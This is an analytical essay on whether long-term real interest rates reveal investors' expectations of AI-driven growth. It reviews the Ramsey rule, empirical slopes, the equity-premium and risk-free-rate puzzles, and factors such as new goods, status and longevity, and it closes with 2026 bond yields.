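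In *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) use surveys from the same firm and find a much steeper slope. They study twelve rich countries from 1990 to 2024, comparing the real rate that forecasters expect five years ahead with the growth they expect for that year. After controlling for stock market volatility and lasting differences between countries, they find that each extra percentage point of expected growth goes with an expected real rate 2.1 points higher. For the United States alone, the slope is 1.8. Growth and volatility together account for about 60% of the variation in expected real rates within countries. On these estimates, a fall of about 0.75 points in expected US growth explains about 1.5 points of the 2.5-point fall in the expected US real rate.

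This slope may be too steep. A forecaster who believes in the Ramsey rule might lower her interest rate forecast simply because she has lowered her growth forecast, and the regression would measure her beliefs about economics rather than the behaviour of savers. Gormsen and Lazarus reply that many of the forecasters work for large financial firms that help set bond prices. They also find that, across the G7 countries, the change in interest rates not explained by growth and volatility closely matches the change in stock valuations. This check is useful because forecasters do not set stock prices, but it has only seven data points.

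Caution is also needed because real rates and growth forecasts both drifted down for most of the period, and two series that fall together will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. When Gormsen and Lazarus compare three-year changes instead, the slope drops to 0.3 for the twelve countries and 0.5 for the United States, close to the average of 0.53 in the 2023 draft.

Slopes estimated from changes may understate the link, however, because survey errors matter more when the true movements are small. Suppose the standard deviation is about 0.5 points for growth expectations over the decades, 0.1 points for their changes from one survey to the next, and 0.2 points for the error in each survey. A true slope of 2 would then be estimated as 1.7 in levels and 0.2 in changes. The nominal-yield slopes in the table fit this explanation, since they are much higher over five years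 than between surveys. The linked-bond slope for GDP does not, since it is 0.99 between surveys and 0.40 over five years. The true slope could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.

### Real yields and later growth

Chow and colleagues also compare yields with the growth that actually followed. Each point in their plots pairs a country's inflation-linked yield at the end of a year with its average GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Only Britain and the United States have data for the 15- and 20-year horizons.

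Higher yields preceded faster growth at all three horizons. The forum post uses a line through these points to forecast growth from yields. The American ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 gives a forecast of 2.6% growth a year over the following decade, and the British yield of −0.2% gives 0.7%. An extra percentage point of yield therefore goes with about one extra percentage point of growth. Chow and colleagues say this takes the fitted line "far too seriously".

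The plots contain much less information than the number of points suggests, because the periods overlap. With complete data up to 2022, the ten-year plot would have 82 points, 28 of them British. The decade after 1990 shares nine years with the decade after 1991, so the 28 British points cover fewer than four separate decades. The other countries add two or three decades each, but these are largely the same decades, and the four economies often boomed and slumped together. At the twenty-year horizon, each of the two countries has only one complete non-overlapping period. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and ran no formal tests on the plots.

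Another plot in the forum post, covering 39 rich and middle-income countries since 1954, also slopes upwards, but it compares nominal yields with nominal GDP growth. This is weak evidence, because inflation raises both and would produce an upward slope even if real rates were unrelated to real growth. A few points for Greece go against the trend, because lenders feared default and charged high rates just before the economy shrank.

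The financial writer Matthew Klein points out that real interest rates rose during the American productivity boom of the 1990s, and that they started well above the yields of recent years. With only one episode, though, we can't separate the effect of growth from everything else that happened in that decade.

### The unfinished causal test

None of these comparisons shows that growth expectations cause real rates to rise. Causation could instead run from rates to expectations. If foreign investors became more willing to lend to a country, its interest rate would fall, and forecasters might expect faster growth because borrowing had become cheaper. This would make any positive effect of growth expectations on rates look smaller than it is.

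Chow and colleagues planned to deal with this by using news about patents. They would use Kogan and co-authors' 2017 measure of valuable new patents to check whether bursts of patenting raised first growth forecasts and then real rates. The test would require patent news to affect interest rates only through expected growth. That condition might not hold, because a new technology can also make the future less certain, which would lower rates.

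The introduction to the 2023 draft presents this patent test as part of the evidence for a causal effect, but the results section contains only a description of the test and the words "In progress". The December 2024 abstract still says that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. Later accounts of the paper mention only correlations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), for example, describes it as finding a cross-country correlation between growth expectations and long-term real rates. Without published results from the patent test or a similar one, the causal claim depends on economic theory.

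### Evidence from longer periods

Most research on longer periods gives the theory less support. James Hamilton and three co-authors (2016) studied American and international data going back to the nineteenth century and concluded that the link between trend growth and the normal level of the American policy rate was much looser than economists tended to think. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019) compared American real rates, mostly from 1890 to 2016, with more than thirty possible influences. Faster productivity growth, which in theory should raise real rates, was not associated with higher ones. Claudio Borio and several co-authors examined nineteen countries since 1870 and found no consistent relationship between real rates and growth or the other usual determinants of saving and investment.

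The longest series comes from Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*. They find that real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century since the fourteenth century, while growth in output and population rose.

The conflict may come from the length of the loans studied. Hamilton and his co-authors relied on short-term rates, where central bank policy can hide the effect of long-run growth. This objection is weaker against Lunsford and West, who looked for correlations that last for decades, and it does not apply to Rogoff and colleagues, who studied loans with an average maturity of just over ten years.

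Chow and colleagues criticise Lunsford and West, Borio and his co-authors, and Schmelzing's earlier work for using backward-looking formulas to estimate expected inflation. But random errors in measuring the real interest rate would only make its relationship with growth less precise. To weaken or reverse the relationship on average, the errors would have to be related to growth, as they might be in wartime. During the Second World War, the Federal Reserve held American bond yields down while output boomed and prices rose. A formula that assumes high inflation will continue would give very low real rates in those years of very fast growth, even if lenders expected prices to stabilise after the war. The choice of formula matters little for the seven-century trend, though, since Rogoff and colleagues find the same pattern with several measures of expected inflation.

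Default risk is a better explanation for that trend. Chow and colleagues point out that Schmelzing's estimates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to fear that governments would not repay. Rogoff and colleagues include declining default risk among the possible causes of the long fall, along with easier trading in bonds and the effect of growing wealth on people's patience. They consistently find breaks in the trend at two dates, one of which is 1557, when three of the largest sovereign borrowers in Europe defaulted.

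The predicted effect of growth is small compared with the trend, so such forces could easily hide it. Real rates fell by 1.7 points per century, or about 12 points over seven hundred years. Over the same period, growth in consumption per person rose from almost nothing to perhaps 2% a year, which with η at 1 should have raised real rates by 2 points. If safer and more tradeable bonds lowered yields by 14 points, rates would have fallen by 12 points even though growth raised them exactly as the Ramsey rule predicts. The seven-century record therefore provides no evidence for the rule and only poor evidence against it.

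The last 150 years are harder to reconcile with the theory. The long downward trend in real rates does not appear in data for that period alone, according to NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, and default risk in the largest economies was mostly low. Rogoff and colleagues cite an estimate by Marco Del Negro and co-authors that the world real rate stayed between 1% and 2% for about a century after 1870, rose in the late 1970s and then fell steadily. Rich countries grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than ever before or since, yet real rates were unremarkable and rose only after growth had slowed. Governments controlled interest rates and capital flows in the earlier decades, and central banks fought inflation in the later ones, so this episode can be consistent with the theory, but only if something other than growth caused the main movements in rates.

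The positive results in the 2023 draft come mostly from the final part of this history, when growth and real rates both declined. Slower population growth may have contributed to both declines. The plots use total GDP, while the Ramsey rule concerns consumption per person, and a country whose workforce stops expanding will have slower total growth even if income per person grows as fast as before. Lunsford and West found that real rates were higher when total hours of work grew faster, but found no such link for productivity. If slower population growth lowered both GDP growth and interest rates, some of the correlation has no bearing on AI, which would raise output per person.

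### From ordinary growth to 30%

Each slope implies an EIS of one divided by that slope. The last column shows how much the real rate would rise if growth went from 2% to 30% and the same linear relationship still held.

| Regression | Slope | Implied EIS | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, nominal yields, levels | 0.19 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Gormsen and Lazarus, twelve countries, changes | 0.3 | 3.3 | 8 |
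| Chow and colleagues, average of changes | 0.53 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Chow and colleagues, linked bonds, levels | 0.65 | 1.5 | 18 |
| Gormsen and Lazarus, twelve countries, levels | 2.1 | 0.5 | 59 |

The first two rows imply an EIS above 3, far higher than studies of household behaviour suggest. Noisy data are probably a better explanation for those slopes than households being unusually willing to shift consumption over time.

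International lending also flattens the slopes. If capital moved freely and investors expected exchange rates to stay the same, every country would have the same real rate. A comparison between countries would then give a slope of zero, even if η were 2. Gormsen and Lazarus suspect that foreign demand for American assets may have lowered American rates in the 1990s by more than the fall in expected growth would have. AI that raised growth everywhere would leave no slow-growing countries to lend to the rest, so the world rate could rise by more than these comparisons suggest.

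All the figures in the last column are extrapolations, however. Long-run growth forecasts in the surveys run from about 0% to 8%, so growth of 30% is 22 points beyond the fastest in the data. The fastest growers are mostly poorer countries, where default and inflation make real rates hardest to measure. The draft also leaves out any survey in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a point, so its regressions say least about sudden, large revisions, which is what news of transformative AI would bring. (With those observations included, the slopes keep their signs and mostly remain significant.)

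Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty. For inflation-linked bonds and GDP growth, the slope of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.08, which implies a rise in real rates of 12 to 21 percentage points if the relationship stays linear. Chow and colleagues doubt it would stay linear for a change this large. The EIS and the amount of uncertainty could both change, and in the model posted on Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls even though growth reaches only 11%, not far outside the range of the data.

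Halperin relies on the direction of the effect, not its size. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of the economists Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, he told them that macroeconomics has a poor record of precise prediction and that he did not want to turn market prices into numerical forecasts. Pressed for numbers, he said that a real rate above 10% would mean investors expected extraordinary growth, and that even a one-point rise in long-term rates would surprise and interest him. A rate above 10% would be hard to explain any other way, but a one-point rise could easily have another cause, because real rates have often moved that far without a comparable change in growth forecasts.

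## Does the model explain ordinary interest rates and stock returns?

The Ramsey rule predicts the level of the safe interest rate as well as its response to growth. The preferences behind the rule also imply how much more stocks should earn than safe debt. With ordinary parameters, the predicted safe rate is too high and the predicted extra return on stocks is far too low.

### The equity premium puzzle

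In *The Equity Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1985) compared the model with American data from 1889 to 1978. Their safe asset is short-term debt, mostly Treasury bills from 1931 onwards. All figures are in percent a year, after inflation.

| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Return on stocks | 6.98 | 16.54 |
| Return on safe short-term debt | 0.80 | 5.67 |
| Equity premium (the gap between the two) | 6.18 | 16.67 |
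| Growth of consumption per person | 1.83 | 3.57 |

Stocks are risky, so they should earn more than safe debt. In the model, though, a fall in share prices is especially painful only if it comes when people are consuming little and an extra dollar is worth a lot to them. The premium is therefore roughly

premium = η × (standard deviation of stock returns) × (standard deviation of consumption growth) × (correlation between them)

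Consumption doesn't vary much. When it is 3.57% lower than expected, marginal utility is only about 7% higher if η is 2, so losing money then is not much worse than losing it in any other year. Even if stocks and consumption were perfectly correlated, the premium would be 2 × 16.67% × 3.57%, or about 1.2 percentage points.

Mehra and Prescott's own model gives a smaller equity premium, because its stocks pay out the economy's whole consumption and are much less volatile than real stocks. They tried every η up to 10 and every non-negative rate of impatience. The largest premium they found was 0.35 percentage points, among combinations that kept the average safe rate between 0% and 4%.

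The puzzle is worse in data since the Second World War, when consumption was smoother. In *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, Cochrane (2008) puts the post-war premium at about 8 percentage points, the standard deviation of stock returns at 16% and that of consumption growth at 1.5%. Even if stock returns and consumption growth were perfectly correlated, η would have to be 33 to explain the premium. Someone with an η of 33 would refuse a coin flip that would either double her consumption or cut it by more than about 2%. The highest correlation Cochrane reports is 0.41, which raises the required η to 80.

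Investors may not have expected such a large premium. The estimate from fifty years of data has a standard error of 2.8 points, and Cochrane suspects that post-war growth pleasantly surprised people who in 1947 had feared a return to depression. Mehra's figures back to 1802 give an average premium of 3.9 points. But even a premium of 2.5 points would require an η of at least 10, given post-war consumption data.

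### The risk-free rate puzzle

In the standard model, assuming that people are very averse to risk means assuming a high η, which also makes them want to borrow against ordinary growth. Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, calculated both returns for a range of parameters. The table shows his results for the standard model with ρ at about 2%.

| η | Equity premium | Safe rate |
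|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 5 | 0.89% | 9.56% |
| 10 | 2.37% | 14.26% |
| 20 | 6.37% | 15.01% |
| 45 | 17.53% | −12.00% |
| Actual, 1889–1978 | 6.20% | 0.75% |

An η of 20 matches the equity premium but gives a safe rate of 15%, which is far too high. Weil called this second failure the risk-free rate puzzle, the puzzle of why the safe rate is so low if people are so unwilling to shift consumption over time.

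Precautionary saving lowers the predicted rate, but not by enough. Cochrane uses the version of the Ramsey rule for ordinary percentage growth, r = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)Var. With η at 33, growth of 1%, a standard deviation of 1.5% and no impatience (ρ = 0), the rate is 0 + 33 − 13 = 20%. A 5% rate would require ρ to be −15%, meaning that people care much more about next year's wellbeing than about this year's.

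The last row of Weil's table shows that when η is high enough, precautionary saving pulls the predicted safe rate back down. The prediction passes through the true rate somewhere between an η of 20 and 45, but this match is fragile. With Mehra and Prescott's data, no impatience and an η of 28, the formula gives a rate of about zero. If the standard deviation of consumption growth fell from 3.57% to 3.07%, the rate would jump by 13 points, and each extra point of expected growth would add 28 points. Real rates in rich countries have never moved like that, so ordinary data are strong evidence against an η this high in the Ramsey rule.

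### Direct tests of the Euler equation

The equation can also be tested without building a model of the whole economy, using a method from Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*. If savers follow the Euler equation, then

E[(β(C₂/C₁)^(−η)(1 + R) − 1) × z] = 0

Here R is the return on any asset and z is anything savers already knew when they chose how much to save, such as last quarter's consumption growth. If z could predict the term in round brackets, savers could have done better by saving more or less. Hansen and Singleton look for the β and η that bring these averages closest to zero, then test whether the remaining errors are too big to be due to chance.

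As Cochrane describes their results, the data decisively reject the model. Estimates from one asset at a time look sensible, with η near 1, although they are imprecise. But no sensible η can explain the returns on stocks and safe debt together. Cochrane doesn't treat a formal rejection as fatal, since the most successful model of stock returns of the 1990s also fails such tests, and he gives more weight to the size of the errors.

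Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba (2007), in *Euler equations and money market interest rates*, used American data to forecast consumption growth, calculated the interest rate that the Euler equation implies, and compared it with the Federal Funds rate, the overnight rate that the central bank targets. The correlations were generally negative, meaning that the predicted rate tended to fall when the actual rate rose.

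In a 2002 draft, Canzoneri and colleagues compare the real interest rates implied by the model with actual real rates from 1965 to 1999. With η at 2, the implied rate averages 7.2% and the actual rate 2.7%, and the correlation between them is −0.38. The implied rate fell between 1979 and 1982, when the Federal Reserve was raising actual rates to fight inflation. Some households may just spend what they earn, so the researchers also assumed that such households receive half of all income and applied the equation only to everyone else's consumption. The correlation was still −0.23.

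They attribute this to monetary policy. After a rate increase, consumption declines gradually over several quarters, rather than dropping at once and then recovering as in the textbook account. Expected consumption growth is therefore low just when the central bank has made rates high.

Noahpinion's *the equation at core of modern macro* (2014) uses this work to argue more generally that if the Euler equation is wrong, so are the models built on it. According to the post, the macroeconomist Martin Eichenbaum, whose own models use the equation, told a conference that he hoped to get rid of it in the next version. The post also cautions that one paper cannot settle the matter.

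The negative correlation is weaker evidence against an argument about long-term rates. If a rate increase lowers consumption by 2% over a year and consumption returns to its old path two years later, average growth over ten years is unchanged, so changes over a few quarters are a poor guide to ten-year yields.

### Repairs to the model

Economists have proposed many changes to make the model fit observed interest rates and stock returns. Some only lower the safe rate the model predicts, while others also change how that rate responds to growth.

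Recursive preferences separate risk aversion from the EIS, but Weil showed that this alone doesn't explain the premium. If growth is independent from year to year, the premium depends only on risk aversion, which still has to be implausibly high. With a risk aversion of 45 and an EIS of 0.1, his model gives a premium of 5.7% and a safe rate of 0.9%, close to the actual figures. Lowering risk aversion to a more normal 1, with the same EIS, cuts the premium to about 0.5% and raises the safe rate to at least 21%.

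Bansal and Yaron's model adds long-run risk, the risk that growth will speed up or slow down for many years at a time. News of a long slowdown lowers share prices the same day, so investors demand a higher return on stocks even if consumption barely changes that year. Barro and Jin (2016) find that such risks contribute moderately to explaining the equity premium. Bansal and Yaron's EIS of 1.5 keeps the safe rate low. It also means that each extra percentage point of expected growth raises that rate by only 0.67 points, if risk stays the same.

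Adding habits is another way to repair the model. In a 1999 model by John Campbell and John Cochrane, wellbeing depends on how far consumption exceeds a habit, which slowly follows other people's consumption. If the habit is 95% of current consumption, a 2% fall in consumption removes two-fifths of the excess over the habit. This makes people extremely cautious. In an example in *Macro-Finance*, precautionary saving lowers the safe rate by 48 percentage points.

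Campbell and Cochrane designed the habit so that the safe rate stays constant. In a recession, people want to borrow against the recovery but also want to save in case things get worse, and the two motives cancel. They cancel only for ups and downs around a steady trend, so faster trend growth would still raise the safe rate. The habit would eventually grow faster too, and with the model's usual parameters the rate would rise by 2 percentage points for each extra percentage point of trend growth.

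Other kinds of habit make the safe rate far too sensitive. Canzoneri and colleagues tested a model by Jeffrey Fuhrer in which people judge their consumption against the previous quarter's, and its implied real rate ranges from −62% to 94%. Campbell and Cochrane's model gives a realistic average rate of 2.3%, but when Canzoneri and colleagues use forecasts of consumption growth as inputs, the implied rate's correlation with actual rates is −0.38, the same as in the standard model.

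Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that rare disasters could explain low safe rates and high stock returns, and Robert Barro later developed the idea. Suppose η is 4, ρ is 3% and consumption grows by 2% in normal years. Without disasters, the safe rate is 11% and the equity premium is zero. If there is also a 1.5% chance each year that consumption and share prices both fall by 40%, while safe bonds pay in full, an extra dollar would be worth almost eight times as much after such a fall. The safe rate therefore drops to 1.4% and the premium rises to almost 4%.

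Adding rare disasters to the model nearly solves both puzzles with a moderate η, although Weil considered Rietz's extreme catastrophes "somewhat absurd". Economists also find it hard to check the assumed probability of such rare events. If the risk of disaster stays the same, each extra percentage point of growth in normal years still adds 4 percentage points to the interest rate.

Uninsured income risk works in a similar way. Average consumption is smooth, but individuals lose jobs and businesses, and few can insure against that. Suppose η is 2 and each person's consumption also varies by about 10% a year because of these individual risks. Precautionary saving then lowers the safe rate by 2 points, from 5% to 3%. Chow and colleagues cite a result by the economist Iván Werning that this kind of risk lowers the rate without changing how it responds to growth, provided that individual risk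 does not vary with the state of the economy. The relationship is more complicated if individual risk does vary, and AI might well change that risk. If the individual variation doubled to 20%, the rate would fall by another 6 points, enough to cancel the effect of 3 points of extra growth.

Investors also accept lower yields on government debt because it is safe and easy to sell. If this convenience is worth one percentage point a year, the observed rate is one point below the rate in the Ramsey rule. The observed rate still responds to growth by the same amount, unless the value of convenience changes. Convenience can explain part of why the safe rate is low, but not the whole equity premium. Cochrane points out that some kinds of stock have earned much more than others relative to their risk, which a feature specific to bonds cannot explain.

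None of these repairs is generally accepted. *Macro-Finance* concludes that no model has yet explained all the facts with low risk aversion. The table gives each repair's safe rate in ordinary times, using the examples above, and its prediction if growth rose from 2% to 30% and nothing else changed. The last row uses the forum post's values of 1 for η and 1% for ρ.

| Repair | Safe rate at 2% growth | Safe rate at 30% growth |
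|---|---|---|
| Recursive preferences (EIS 1.5, risk aversion 10) | 2% | 21% |
| Campbell and Cochrane's habits | 2.3% | 58% |
| Rare disasters (η = 4) | 1.4% | 113% |
| Uninsured income risk (η = 2) | 3% | 59% |
| Premium for safe, liquid assets (η = 1) | 2% | 30% |

All five give realistic rates in ordinary times, so we can't use today's rates to determine which one is right. But the rates they predict under 30% growth differ by more than 90 percentage points.

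### Can such a model reveal beliefs about AI?

Taken literally, the Ramsey rule fits ordinary interest rates poorly. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, the American 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would mean that investors expected growth of only 0.3% a year for three decades, which hardly anyone did. More probably, precautionary saving, convenience yields or something else holds the rate about 3.4 points below what the rule predicts for 2% growth. But if economists need an unexplained adjustment of 3.4 points to make the rule fit normal times, it is unclear why they should trust it about AI.

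The best reply is that such errors would be too small to obscure the effect of 30% growth. Chow and colleagues write that an increase in growth of this size might reasonably be expected to "drown out" everything else that moves real rates. In Canzoneri and colleagues' figures, the gap between the implied and actual real rates had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, after allowing for the difference in averages. If investors became certain that 30% growth was about to start, the rate would rise by 28 points with η at 1, almost eight times that standard deviation.

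This reply works only when investors are confident and the boom is close. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of a boom starting in twenty years, the thirty-year yield rises by only about 0.3 points. The model's errors may be smaller for long-term rates, which are steadier than the short-term rates that Canzoneri and colleagues studied, but a rise of 0.3 points would still be very hard to detect.

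The reply also assumes that the errors would stay roughly the same as AI advanced. In the disaster example, if 30% growth were certain, cancelling its effect would take a 35% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption, which few people would believe. But if investors see only a 10% chance of a boom in twenty years, raising the yearly risk of disaster from 1.5% to 1.6% would be more than enough to cancel its effect on the thirty-year yield. Someone who takes AI seriously could easily believe both that a boom is possible and that the risk of disaster has risen slightly.

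## Could people become much richer without interest rates rising?

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. The Ramsey rule assumes this, because it makes marginal utility depend only on how much people consume. Without that assumption, and leaving uncertainty aside, the rule becomes

r = ρ + λ + d

where d is the yearly rate at which marginal utility falls. In the Ramsey rule, d equals ηg. But if something else keeps marginal utility high while people get richer, d could be zero even at 30% growth, and a negative d would lower rates. The extinction hazard λ stays in the equation whatever happens to d.

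### New goods

Suppose bread is the only good, a household spends $100 a week on it, and utility is logarithmic. An extra dollar of bread then adds 1/100 of a unit of wellbeing. Ten years later the household has $200 a week, and prices haven't changed. If bread is still the only good, an extra dollar adds 1/200, half as much. If someone has invented recorded music by then, and the household values it in the same way as bread, the household spends $100 on each and an extra dollar still adds 1/100. Spending doubles in both cases, but with ρ at 1%, the ten-year interest rate is about 8% without music and 1% with it.

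In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines that the people of the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, consume only horses. He suspects that no number of horses would make a middle-class member of the Horde as well off as a middle-class American today. More horses bring wellbeing closer to a ceiling, and new products raise that ceiling.

His model has a range of N equally priced goods, each with its own isoelastic utility and an η above 1. Someone who spends C in total buys C/N of each, so an extra dollar adds (C/N)^(−η). If spending and the range of goods both double, marginal utility stays the same. With the extinction hazard added, his version of the Ramsey rule is

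r = ρ + λ + η(g − n)

where n is the yearly growth of the range of goods. Trammell later told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and the formula shows why this matters here: a growth forecast alone does not determine the interest rate.

A new good widens the range of goods only if it is a poor substitute for existing ones. A loaf twice the usual size does not, because people could already buy two loaves. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019) similarly distinguishes product groups from brands. In his model, growth in product groups raises future marginal utility, which makes people save more and lowers the safe interest rate.

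Nicholas Decker applied this idea to AI in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025. He pointed out that televisions have become much better as well as cheaper. He argued that if AI improved goods while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more wellbeing in the future, so people would save more and interest rates might fall.

Better quality can also raise interest rates. Suppose one new television is as good as two old ones. A future dollar then buys twice as much television, but people who already have better televisions gain less from further improvement. These two effects cancel if η is 1. If η is above 1, a future dollar is worth less than it would be without the improvement, so interest rates rise.

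Official price indices miss some of this improvement. *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* estimates that the quality of durable goods has risen by at least 5.8% a year, more than double the rate implied by the consumer price index. Suppose AI made the quality of everything people buy rise three percentage points a year faster, but the indices missed all of the extra improvement and measured growth stayed the same. The yield on inflation-linked bonds would rise by 3 points if η is 2, but fall by 1.5 points if η is 0.5. Decker's conclusion therefore requires either an EIS above one (η below 1) or improvements that let people do something new.

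### How many new goods would it take?

Past growth also brought new goods, so estimates of η from past growth and interest rates already include some of their effect. Suppose the true η is 2, ρ is 1%, consumption grows by 2% a year and the real rate is 3%. Trammell's formula implies that the range of goods grows by 1% a year, half as fast as consumption. An economist who ignored new goods would conclude that η was 1. If AI raised consumption growth to 30% and the range of goods still grew half as fast, the real rate would be 1 + 2 × 15 = 31%, the same as in the 2023 forum post. New goods lower this prediction only if they account for a larger share of growth than they did in the past.

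| Yearly growth in the range of goods | Real rate at 30% consumption growth (η = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 29% | 3% |
| 32% | −3% |

The interest rate would stay at 3% only if the range of goods grew by 29% a year. After a decade, there would be about eighteen times as many kinds of goods, not counting close substitutes.

The prediction is more sensitive to growth in the range of goods if the true η is higher. Trammell thinks new goods can help explain why people who strongly dislike risk still save a lot for a richer future, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). If the true η is 10, the same past data imply that the range of goods grew 90% as fast as consumption. At 30% growth, that proportion again gives a rate of 31%. If the proportion rose to 95%, the rate would be 16%.

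Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that the possibility of new goods was one of the two or three best objections to his thesis, but he rejected the objection for two reasons. First, higher growth has gone with higher real rates in the past, so new goods have not outweighed the usual effect of growth on rates. Second, with 30% growth, people would be rich enough to afford the new goods without having saved for them.

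The historical evidence is useful only if AI brings a similar mix of growth, and Halperin finds it quite plausible that AI will favour new varieties. He knows of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new varieties. His point about affordability is right for a good that people buy once. Someone who earns a million dollars a year can easily buy a $5,000 virtual reality headset, and her next dollar will go on something less important. But in Trammell's model there are always more new goods to buy, so being rich doesn't make the next dollar unimportant.

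A better reply is that interest rates depend on what investors expect to want, and hardly anyone in 1980 expected to want a smartphone. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Decker's post, thought new goods had "mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility as people get richer. The commenter, who had earlier raised the objection in response to the 2023 post, also guessed that most investors who foresaw an AI boom would expect an extra dollar to become less valuable to them. If so, low rates are still evidence that few investors foresee a boom.

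AI might also lead to the post-scarcity economy that Andrews and Farboodi mention, in which everyone can consume without limit. An extra dollar would be worth nothing in such an economy, so expecting one would raise interest rates, much as expecting extinction does.

### Status

People may also want money partly to keep up with others. As Trammell explains, someone whose income suddenly tripled might have little use for another dollar. But if everyone else's income had tripled too, the extra dollar would still help her compete.

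Chow and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a person's wellbeing depends only on the difference between their consumption and the average. Growth that raises everyone's consumption by the same amount does not change these differences, so it leaves interest rates unchanged.

The result is different if people care about the ratio of their consumption to the average. Suppose everyone's consumption rises from $50,000 to $1 million a year. An extra $1,000 puts someone 2% ahead of the average before the rise, but only 0.1% ahead after it. Marginal utility therefore falls to a twentieth of its old level, even though nobody's relative position has changed.

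The table shows the ten-year real rate under several such assumptions if consumption grows by 30% a year, with η at 2 and ρ at 1%.

| What wellbeing depends on | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Own consumption | 61% |
| Own consumption minus 90% of the average | 61% |
| Ratio of own consumption to the average | 31% |
| Own consumption and, separately, its difference from the average | 8% |
| Only the difference from the average | 1% |

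Subtracting 90% of the average changes nothing, because the remaining tenth still grows twentyfold. The 8% row assumes that half of today's marginal utility comes from a person's own consumption and half from status. Growth almost eliminates the consumption half but leaves the status half intact, so marginal utility can't fall below half its present level. Growth would therefore add at most 2.3 percentage points to a thirty-year yield, however rich people became. Chow and colleagues say that growth would still raise rates as long as people don't care purely about status. That is true of every row except the last, but status could make the rise much smaller.

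The best-known evidence that people care about status is the Easterlin paradox. At any given time, richer people report being happier than poorer people, but average happiness does not seem to rise as a country grows richer. Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, considers several objections, including that happiness scores may not be comparable over time and that there may be no paradox. People might also get used to higher incomes, which could explain the paradox without status. Even if status does explain it, the paradox doesn't show whether people care about ratios or differences, because average happiness would stay flat in both cases. Interest rates, however, would rise by 30 points in one case and not at all in the other.

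The link between growth forecasts and real rates is more informative. All sixteen slopes in the 2023 draft are positive. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with their compatriots', growth shared across a country would not affect its interest rate. The positive slopes therefore suggest that status is only part of what people care about, although the draft does not establish that growth caused the higher rates. People also buy many things, such as heating and medicine, that they would want regardless of what their neighbours had.

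Competition for wealth could even raise interest rates. In the model from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households with more capital will receive a larger share of future AI labour, so everyone saves more before AI arrives. Households that lend their money instead of buying capital give up part of that share, so they will lend only at an interest rate above the return on capital.

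All this assumes that AI makes everyone richer together. If only some people gain, as in the model posted on Marginal Revolution, the interest rate depends on who holds the bonds.

### Longer and healthier lives

AI might also lengthen people's lives, giving them more years to save for. A commenter on the forum version of Decker's post suggested that this would make an extra dollar more valuable.

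Having to support oneself for longer is a fairly weak reason to save more, because distant years are cheap to pay for in advance. At a real interest rate of 3%, an income of $1 a year costs about $23 today if it lasts forty years, $30 if it lasts eighty and $33 if it lasts forever. Someone who expected to live forever would need only about 44% more savings than someone planning for forty years. If they also expected to be twenty times richer, they could easily cover the difference later.

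Better health could make money more valuable in old age, when people might otherwise be too ill to enjoy spending it. If better health made each dollar worth 20% more to people in thirty years, the thirty-year yield would fall by 0.6 percentage points. That fall is tiny compared with the effect of 30% growth that people are certain will happen, but it is about twice the rise in the earlier example of a 10% chance of a boom starting in twenty years.

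Life extension could cancel the effect of growth completely if people could keep buying extra years at a constant price. Someone with twice as much money could then live twice as long at the same standard of living, and her second million dollars would be worth as much to her as her first. But if each extra year cost more than the last, an extra dollar would again become less valuable as people got richer. Another commenter similarly argued that much depends on how much more the second added century costs than the first.

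Life extension might instead be a single treatment with a fixed price. If it cost $200,000, someone who expected to earn $1 million a year could pay for it out of her income, and extra savings would not lengthen her life further. Someone who expected to keep earning $50,000 a year would have a strong reason to start saving now.

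## How can expected future real rates be read from bond yields?

The thirty-year inflation-linked US government bond yielded 3.24% on 19 November 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). That is about twice the 1.6% in Chow and colleagues' forum post, and half a point above the 2.75% that Halperin quoted to the Mercatus Center on 31 March. The March average was 2.62%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) puts the yield's low point at −0.44%, in November 2021.

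British yields have risen even further. The government sold an index-linked bond that matures in 2049 at a real yield of 2.16% in April 2026 (UK Debt Management Office, *Quarterly Review*, 2026) and sold more of it at 2.5% in September (Newsquawk, *UK DMO sells GBP 900mln 1.875%*). The other British figures in the table are for a bond that matures in 2073.

| Date | US 30-year real yield | UK long-dated real yield |
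|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | −0.4% | −2.4% (2073 bond) |
| Late 2022 | 1.6% | −0.4% (2073 bond) |
| March and April 2026 | 2.75% | 2.2% (2049 bond) |
| Latest | 3.24% (19 November) | 2.5% (2049 bond, 3 September) |

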